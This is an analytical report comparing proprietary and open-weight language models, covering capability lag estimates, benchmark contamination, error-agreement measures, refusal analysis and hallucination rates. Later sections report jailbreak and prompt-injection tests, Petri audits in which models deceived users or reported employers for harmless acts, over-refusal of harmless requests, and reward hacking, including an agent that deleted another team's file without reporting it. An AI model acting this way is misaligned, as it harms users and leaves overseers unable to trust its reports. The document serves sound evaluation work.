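V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's chart also shows a straight trend line fitted to each country's frontier models. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI defines these as models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country.

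If GPT-5 would also have scored about 800, the frontier rose 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the ±28 margin on V4 Pro's score equals only about half a month in either direction. This margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, weights or agent, which could easily shift the estimate by more.

### Why DeepSeek's own results showed near parity

In its technical report, DeepSeek (2026) compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and reported nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified (80.6% against 80.8%) and GPQA Diamond (90.1% against 91.3%). V4 Pro scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (93.5% against 88.8%). CAISI took DeepSeek's results to mean that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

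DeepSeek itself made a more modest claim, estimating that V4 Pro's reasoning was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, it said, the model approached Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that this roughly agrees with estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ by perhaps two to five months.

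**Benchmark selection.** DeepSeek didn't report any of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. One of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, but the overall score uses all nine. DeepSeek's selection can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the seven CAISI benchmarks that DeepSeek didn't report.

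Test questions, or close copies of them, can contaminate a model's training data. Developers can also train for the kinds of question that public benchmarks contain, without using the questions themselves. Either would make a model look better on public tests than on private ones. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, the two tests that CAISI considers uncontaminated. But it also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Nine benchmarks are too few to tell how much of the difference between gaps comes from whether a test is private and how much from the type of task.

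*How far behind are open models* compares proprietary and open-weight models on 17 benchmarks. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures how long after the first proprietary model the first open-weight model crossed each one. The lag was about 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. The paper suggests that developers of open-weight models may train towards the public tests or not fully remove test data from their training sets.

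They also mention bad hosting as a possible explanation. People with private tests often avoid the developer's own API to keep the questions secret, and the third-party hosts they use instead may serve the model badly. CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself and still found large gaps on the private tests, so bad hosting is probably not the main cause. CAISI checked its deployment with GPQA Diamond, which would not have revealed a fault in tool calls. But such a fault would not explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, which is not one of CAISI's agent tests. Contamination can affect proprietary models too. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks in the data, and this access may have exaggerated the open-weight models' lag on that benchmark.

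DeepSeek ran SWE-bench Verified with its own agent, which could take up to 500 steps and keep 512,000 tokens in context. CAISI used the same agent for every model, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. V4 Pro scored about 7 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's, and Opus 4.6 scored about 2 points lower than the figure DeepSeek gives for it. CAISI's setup may therefore have lowered V4 Pro's score by about 5 points more than Opus 4.6's, though V4 Pro's standard error is 2.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. An effect of that size would not explain a 16-point gap on PortBench.

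The choice of benchmarks probably explains most of the disagreement, and training towards public tests is a likely reason why that choice matters so much.

### Criticism of CAISI's method

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large IRT gap to the same three benchmarks and object to each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate the rest. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard.

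The objection to the ARC-AGI-2 scoring seems the weakest. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, each about 6 points above CAISI's figure. CAISI's method lowered both scores by a similar amount, so it probably didn't create the gap between V4 Pro and the others.

The estimated cyber score is a weakness, but V4 Pro's position doesn't depend on it. Averaging the other four domains with equal weight gives V4 Pro 71%, Opus 4.6 77% and GPT-5.5 86%. The secrecy of PortBench is harder to judge, because publishing the test would let outsiders check it but also expose it to contamination.

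Brand and Lambert also argue that simple agents with fixed budgets don't show what either kind of model can do. They want evaluators to use each model's preferred coding agent and tailor the prompts to it. CAISI says it controlled budgets and scaffolding to keep the results comparable. A richer set-up might not help open-weight models more than proprietary ones, which also gain from the agents their developers build for them. Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

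Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, argue more generally that explicit statistical models quantify uncertainty better and show evaluators how difficult the items are. An explicit model also lets readers who reject CAISI's weights see what those weights are.

### Other estimates

CAISI's next estimate of the gap was shorter. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (released six months earlier) on its overall scale and Opus 4.6 (released four months earlier) on cyber tasks.

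The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish.

Epoch AI combines benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and whole benchmarks on one scale so that models evaluated on different benchmarks can be compared. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best available open-weight model with the proprietary frontier for each day since January and averaged the lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for narrower domains.

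*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index from Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Domain | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
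| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Best tested | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
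| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

The estimates in the table use different benchmarks and different definitions of a lag, so the drop from eight months in May to three in December does not show that the gap shrank.

One difference is the date on which the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. CAISI and AISI measure the lag at release, which gives lower figures than measuring it later.

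The rule for deciding when a model has caught up matters even more. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark data many times and counts an open-weight model as level with an older proprietary one if it wins in at least 5% of the samples, meaning it is not significantly worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher instead, the lag rose from four months to six, closer to CAISI's eight.

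The indices also use different data. Epoch AI now includes 59 benchmarks in the ECI, and some of the scores come from developers. It takes each model's best score across effort settings and hosts, so a single bad host doesn't lower an open-weight model's result. But relying on public results can make open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because companies don't always release their best models.

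Within cyber, the gap also depends on the task. AISI found that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on narrow tasks, but got less far than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, in a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI considers its simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The open-weight models still matched the same proprietary ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, so the token budget seems not to matter much for this comparison. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a cyber index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct working exploits. AISI's narrow tasks cover a broader range of skills. This difference, the newer model and the later date may all contribute to Epoch AI's longer lag in October.

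### What a lag cannot tell a buyer

A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it was only about four months behind on cyber tasks, because it matched Opus 4.6 from February. But frontier models had improved sharply in April. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. A company choosing between those two models needs to know about this 32-point difference.

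A lag measures how long open-weight models took to match the most recent proprietary level they have reached. It does not predict when they will catch up with today's best proprietary model. AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that proprietary models made in April.

A model that lags overall can still be as good or better for a particular role. V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6 on CAISI's overall scale, yet it scored 2 points higher on FrontierScience and at least as high on every mathematics test. The two-point lead is within the margin of error, but a company that needs answers to science questions still has little reason to pay more for Opus 4.6. A company that wants its old software rewritten in a new language would care more about PortBench, where V4 Pro was 16 points behind.

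A lower price can outweigh the remaining capability gap. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, a user who can check answers automatically could run V4 Pro many times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt.

Many roles also require a level of capability that doesn't rise when better models come out. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* argues that an open-weight model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 can be good enough for an experienced developer who supervises its work. A better proprietary model would widen the gap in scores, but the developer could keep using the open-weight one with the same results.

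## Measuring how often two backends answer differently

Suppose two backends each get 80% of a benchmark right. If they miss the same items, switching from one to the other doesn't change which answers are right. If they miss entirely different items, one is right and the other wrong on 40% of the benchmark. With independent errors, the expected figure is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A company can't tell from the scores alone which of these to expect.

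### What each measure counts

In the earlier example with 500 items, A alone was right on 40, B alone on 25, both on 360 and neither on 75. Suppose also that each item has four options, and that A and B picked the same wrong option on 45 of the 75 items both got wrong.

Flips are the items that one backend gets right and the other gets wrong. Here there are 65 out of 500, or 13%. The disagreement rate also counts the 30 items on which A and B gave different wrong answers, so it is 95 out of 500, or 19%.

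Two accurate backends agree often simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, the two backends agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. The observed agreement is (360 + 75)/500 = 0.87. If their errors were independent, we would expect agreement of 0.80 × 0.77 + 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.662. Kappa is therefore 0.208/0.338, or about 0.62. A kappa of 0 would mean the errors overlap no more than expected by chance. The highest possible kappa here is 0.91, because backends with different scores can't agree on every item.

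Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement. In the example, observed agreement drops to 405/500 = 0.81, expected agreement to 0.616 + 0.046/3 = 0.631, and the result to 0.48. CAPA can also use the probability each model assigns to each option, which distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

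Comparing response lengths can reveal differences between backends that comparing final answers misses. Evaluators should report both the average signed difference in length and the average absolute difference, because longer and shorter responses cancel out in the signed average. Pape and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B generated over 9,000 fewer tokens per response to GPQA Diamond questions on Ollama than on the reference engine.

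The most detailed measures compare the probabilities p and q that two models give to every possible next token v:

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Suppose the first model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the second model gives them 50% each, the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 0.02. If the second model gives them 40% and 60%, the total variation doubles to 0.2, but the KL divergence quadruples to 0.08.

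| Measure | What it needs | Proprietary against open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Flips, error consistency | Right/wrong marks for each item | Yes |
| Disagreement rate, shared wrong answers | Final answers | Yes, if answers are short enough to match |
| CAPA | Final answers, or probabilities for each option | Yes, usually without the probabilities |
| Length | Text, counted in words or characters unless the tokenizers match | Yes, for visible text only |
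| Total variation, KL divergence | Log-probabilities after identical text, and a shared tokenizer | Rarely |

### Compressed models with unchanged scores

Developers of compressed models used to compare benchmark scores to show that a copy was as good as the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice on Llama 2 and Yi chat models, comparing versions made with six quantization schemes to the 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse.

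Compression turns nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, because a model's wrong answers have a smaller lead in probability over the next option and so change more often. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's top two options differed in probability by 0.76 when the model was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If such a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, it loses 3 right answers and changes about 5 wrong ones. Perhaps 2 of those become right, so five answers flip between right and wrong while the score drops by one point.

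Flips also predicted damage that accuracy scores didn't show. Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers than the originals on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 graded two-turn conversations.

Many reports on compressed models give the KL divergence from the original instead. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or altered copies of 19 open-weight models with the originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The same KL divergence, however, could imply very different numbers of changed tokens on different models and texts. When two copies came from different models and texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation.

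These are changes in single tokens after identical text, so they don't show how many final answers would change. The method is suited to comparing a host's compressed copy of a model with the official weights, but not to comparing two different models, such as GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Errors that different models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two models agreed in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

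Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

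The random baseline probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are much more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer gives the same answer and is marked wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a better baseline. For each question, they measure how often the other models in their sample share a wrong answer. If that happens 60% of the time, it is unremarkable for A and B to share a wrong answer on 45 of 75 items.

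Newer models still share many errors, and models from the same developer seem to share only slightly more. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models current in June 2026. On a mix of older benchmarks, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Shared errors also affect evaluations that use an LLM judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama had scored higher (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge from a third company therefore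 isn't necessarily neutral between a proprietary model and an open-weight one.

### How often a backend disagrees with itself

Generation noise would make backends A and B disagree sometimes even if they were identical. Suppose A gets an item right 90% of the time and B 70%. They will differ on that item in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of paired runs. But two runs of A differ 18% of the time and two runs of B 42%, an average of 30%, so only 4 of the 34 percentage points come from the difference between A and B.

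In general, if A gives answer a with probability p(a) and B gives it with probability q(a), and D is the chance that two runs differ,

excess = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] = ½ Σ (p(a) − q(a))²

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if each backend gives each answer as often as the other does. It is half the maximum mean discrepancy used earlier to test endpoints, with a kernel that counts only identical answers. An evaluator has to run each backend at least twice to estimate it.

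In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran 14 proprietary and open-weight models twice on 294 questions through OpenRouter, requesting a temperature of 0 and the same seed. The baseline in this test was 5.37%, the share of right/wrong marks that changed between the two runs. The table gives this share for six of the models.

| Model | Marks that changed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% |
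| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.9% |

Sonnet 5's figure may be high because OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for that model. OpenRouter may also have sent the two runs of an open-weight model to different hosts. The baseline therefore applies to the whole backend, not just the model, and an evaluator has to measure it under the same conditions as the comparison. If A disagreed with itself as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and B as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, that would account for about 4 of the 13 points of flips in the 500-item example.

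For a self-hosted model, the baseline should include a second engine, or at least a server under a different load. If an LLM judge does the scoring, its inconsistency adds to the total disagreement. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges at temperature 0 changed their verdicts on from 0.13% of items for a Claude Haiku model to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Two numerical estimates are rarely identical, so an evaluator can correlate their errors instead of counting matches. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and 0.59 between answers from two different models. The baseline here is 0.91, since even a perfect copy of the model would not reach 1.

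Identifying which items have changed takes more runs. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, the same 2,000 questions ten times each, then compared the items whose success rate had clearly changed with the flips from a single run at temperature 0. The single run missed 42% of the clear changes, and 25% of the flips it found were not clear changes. These percentages are rough, because Cacioli counts a move from 5 correct answers out of 10 to 7 as a clear change, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

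### What a switch can break

Replacing A with B in the 500-item example lowers the score by only 3 points, but 40 correct answers become wrong and 25 wrong answers become correct. Users who relied on those 40 answers will notice, and any software that other people have built around A's particular mistakes will also be affected. Before switching, the company can have someone read these 65 items to see whether the 40 new errors have anything in common.

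Switching backends does the most harm when the new errors fall mainly on one group. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial in which a model reads patients' records and notes side effects. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. A model with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two more accurate models gave worse estimates. One with 93.6% accuracy that mostly missed side effects in treated patients gave 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy that mostly missed them in untreated patients gave 1.43.

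Real studies show the same problem. Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme in American schools. Every model's grades showed that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the original human graders' scores. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, using some of the models reversed the original finding.

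They also found that leading models on two science and reasoning benchmarks disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. They attribute all of this disagreement to systematic differences, since the models ran with settings meant to remove randomness. Judging by Lee's reruns, some of it may be noise, though probably not most.

### Using one backend to check another

Disagreement is useful when B checks A's work. On the 500 items, a person who reviewed only the 95 disagreements would find 55 of A's 100 errors. They would miss the other 45 because B gave the same wrong answer. Reviewing this 19% of the answers would cut A's error rate from 20% to 9% if the reviewer corrected every error found.

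The share of items that both backends get wrong depends on their error rates p₁ and p₂ and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

A and B are both wrong on 0.046 + 0.62 × 0.168 = 15% of the items. Suppose the company instead used a checker whose errors were less correlated with A's (0.40) but which was wrong 35% of the time. A and this checker would still both be wrong on 14.6% of the items, so the company would gain almost nothing from the greater independence.

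*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found this in practice with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. The researchers used two methods to read the judgements from the models' internal activations. With the first method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second method, that share rose slightly. A company choosing a checker should therefore measure how many of A's errors the checker catches instead of assuming that a different developer is enough.

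Adding more models and taking a majority vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, but the weaker models' votes probably also lowered the result. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is no better than chance, since at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on about 98.7% of questions with four options.

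In Lee's data, the best of the 14 models answered 245 of the 294 questions correctly in both runs, and at least one model did so on 274. Always using the best model for each type of task would recover 21 of the 29 extra questions, though Lee chose those models on the same questions used to score them. The models' different strengths therefore seem to be mostly real, and a company could use a proprietary model for some tasks and an open-weight one for others. Apparent differences between closely related models, however, can be mostly noise. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five versions of one model that differed only in random seed. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to add 11.3 points, but noise alone reproduced 9.6 of them.

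Running backend A several times is cheaper than buying a second backend, but it can't catch an error that A makes every time. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

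## Comparing how backends refuse, guess and misbehave

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 and the proprietary Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be misused. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. A harness that scores refusals as wrong answers would have made Opus 4.7 look bad at hacking, even though it had measured only the model's refusals.

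### Ability, trained tendencies and the host's safeguards

A backend's response to a risky request depends on the model's capabilities, the tendencies it learned in training, and the safeguards its host adds. Refusals that a developer trains into a model are model-level safeguards. They are part of the weights, so they work on any server, but anyone who has the weights can train them away. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that the host runs around the model, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them.

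An evaluator has to decide which of these to leave on.

| Question | System-level safeguards | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most the model can do? | Off | Removed, if possible |
| What does the model itself tend to do? | Off | On |
| What will a customer get? | As the host sells it | On |

CAISI used two of these set-ups in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. For the capability tests, it ran versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off. For the safeguard tests, it ran American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers had configured. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either set of tests, because someone hosting it would start with none. All the models kept their trained refusals in both sets of tests.

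Switching the filters off can change which model looks more capable. On ExploitBench, where an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. If CAISI had left GPT-5.5's filters on, and they had stopped it at the start of half the tasks, counting those tasks as failures would have lowered its score to about 20%, below GLM-5.2's. Dropping the blocked tasks would not fix the comparison, because filters don't block tasks at random.

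Most outside evaluators can't test a proprietary model without its filters, but they can publish the refusal rate next to the score and describe the score as a lower bound on ability.

### How often GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so counting only whether a model complied would have missed this effect.

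GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's written requests but none of SaferAI's ten ExploitBench tasks. The difference in framing probably explains this, since the ExploitBench tasks ask for an exploit without an openly malicious reason, and the agent works on it for up to 300 turns. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

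CAISI also tested whether instructions planted in emails, calendar entries or documents could hijack an agent. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American models.

These comparisons test American models protected by both training and classifiers against Chinese models protected by training alone. They are useful to a customer choosing between GPT-5.5's public API and a self-hosted GLM-5.2. They do not show that OpenAI's training makes a model refuse more than Z.ai's does, because the classifiers may have caused many of the refusals. CAISI would have to repeat the safeguard tests with the classifiers off to find out.

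The results also don't cover Z.ai's own service, which may add filters, and they describe only misuse through prompts. Someone with the weights could remove the refusals entirely. Even the choice of inference engine can affect the results, as Pape and colleagues showed with jailbreaks.

### When the gap depends on the language

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship by asking it politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers matched an average of about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and a minimal share in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

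Testing only in English would have shown a small gap between Kimi and an uncensored model. That result would be accurate for English-speaking users but would mislead a company with customers in China or Taiwan.

### Readiness to refuse and the ability to tell harm from harmlessness

Instructions can change refusals too. A model that refuses more harmful requests than another may be better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each request produces a signal of harmfulness in the model, and that the model refuses when the signal exceeds a threshold. The signal strengths for harmful and harmless requests overlap, so any threshold produces some errors.

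Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The second, c, is the threshold, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily. The table gives three invented models, with d′ and c rounded to whole numbers.

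| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| C | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 |

B separates harmful from harmless requests no better than A does, and it refuses half of all harmless requests, which would make it useless for many purposes. A test with only harmful requests would still rank B as the safest. C handles both kinds of request better than A does.

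*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this analysis to 13 models. It tested the same requests with 72 system prompts, which varied in what they told the model to prioritise and how clearly. The average threshold was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts for all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

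Prompts had much less effect on d′, which averaged 2.25 with prompts that stressed evidence and 2.46 with prompts that stressed answering. Across models, it ranged from 0.98 to 4.08. A company can therefore adjust how readily a backend refuses by rewriting the system prompt, but will probably have to change models to get one that is much better at telling requests apart.

The individual scores are a poor guide to which model that should be. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the ten open-weight models on 850 requests, but the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 because of the cost. Only eight of the requests that all 13 models answered were harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 4.08, while the open-weight Gemma 4 31B (3.02) was close to GPT-6 Astra (3.14) and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88).

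Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only plain refusals. If a model declined a harmful request and suggested a safer alternative, they put the answer in another category and counted it as a failure to refuse. A backend with that style would get a lower d′ even if it never gave harmful help.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found that, among 121 models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of 0.39. Differences in threshold also help to explain this pattern, but they cannot explain why some models do better than others on both measures. GPT-5 scored 90.2 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and 87.9 for answering harmless requests, compared with 70.5 and 67.2 for Claude 3.5.

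### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Declining to answer can also be the right response to an ordinary question. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. What it calls the hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these rates for four proprietary models:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
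|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 4% |

A general ranking doesn't show this difference. The Chinese technology site 极客公园 reports in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article about the mixed reception of GPT-6.2, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 points on Artificial Analysis' overall index and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

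The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it is not the share of answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 240 wrong and declines 160, while another gets 200 right, gets 240 wrong and declines 560. Their hallucination rates are 60% and 30%, yet both gave 240 false answers, and the first gave three times as many correct ones. An evaluator should publish the number of questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

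Many benchmarks encourage guessing by scoring both wrong answers and missing answers as zero. If a benchmark instead deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Two backends may respond differently to this scoring rule, so the prompt should include it.

The same trade-off appeared in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models through the API, with some system-level safeguards relaxed. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions without web access, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less but gave more false answers. In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated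 misuse. The companies did not present the results as an exact comparison because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

Anthropic then released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools in a long conversation with the model under test. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery. In the first trial, in October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the open-weight Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Some models also reported their employer for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water in the sea. They may have been responding to narrative patterns more than to any harm, which is a reason for caution about rates from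 invented scenarios.

### Cheating

Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, and cheating makes it look more capable. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it passes the check without doing the task as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives cheating rates for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

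| Model | Weights | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Private | 0.8% |
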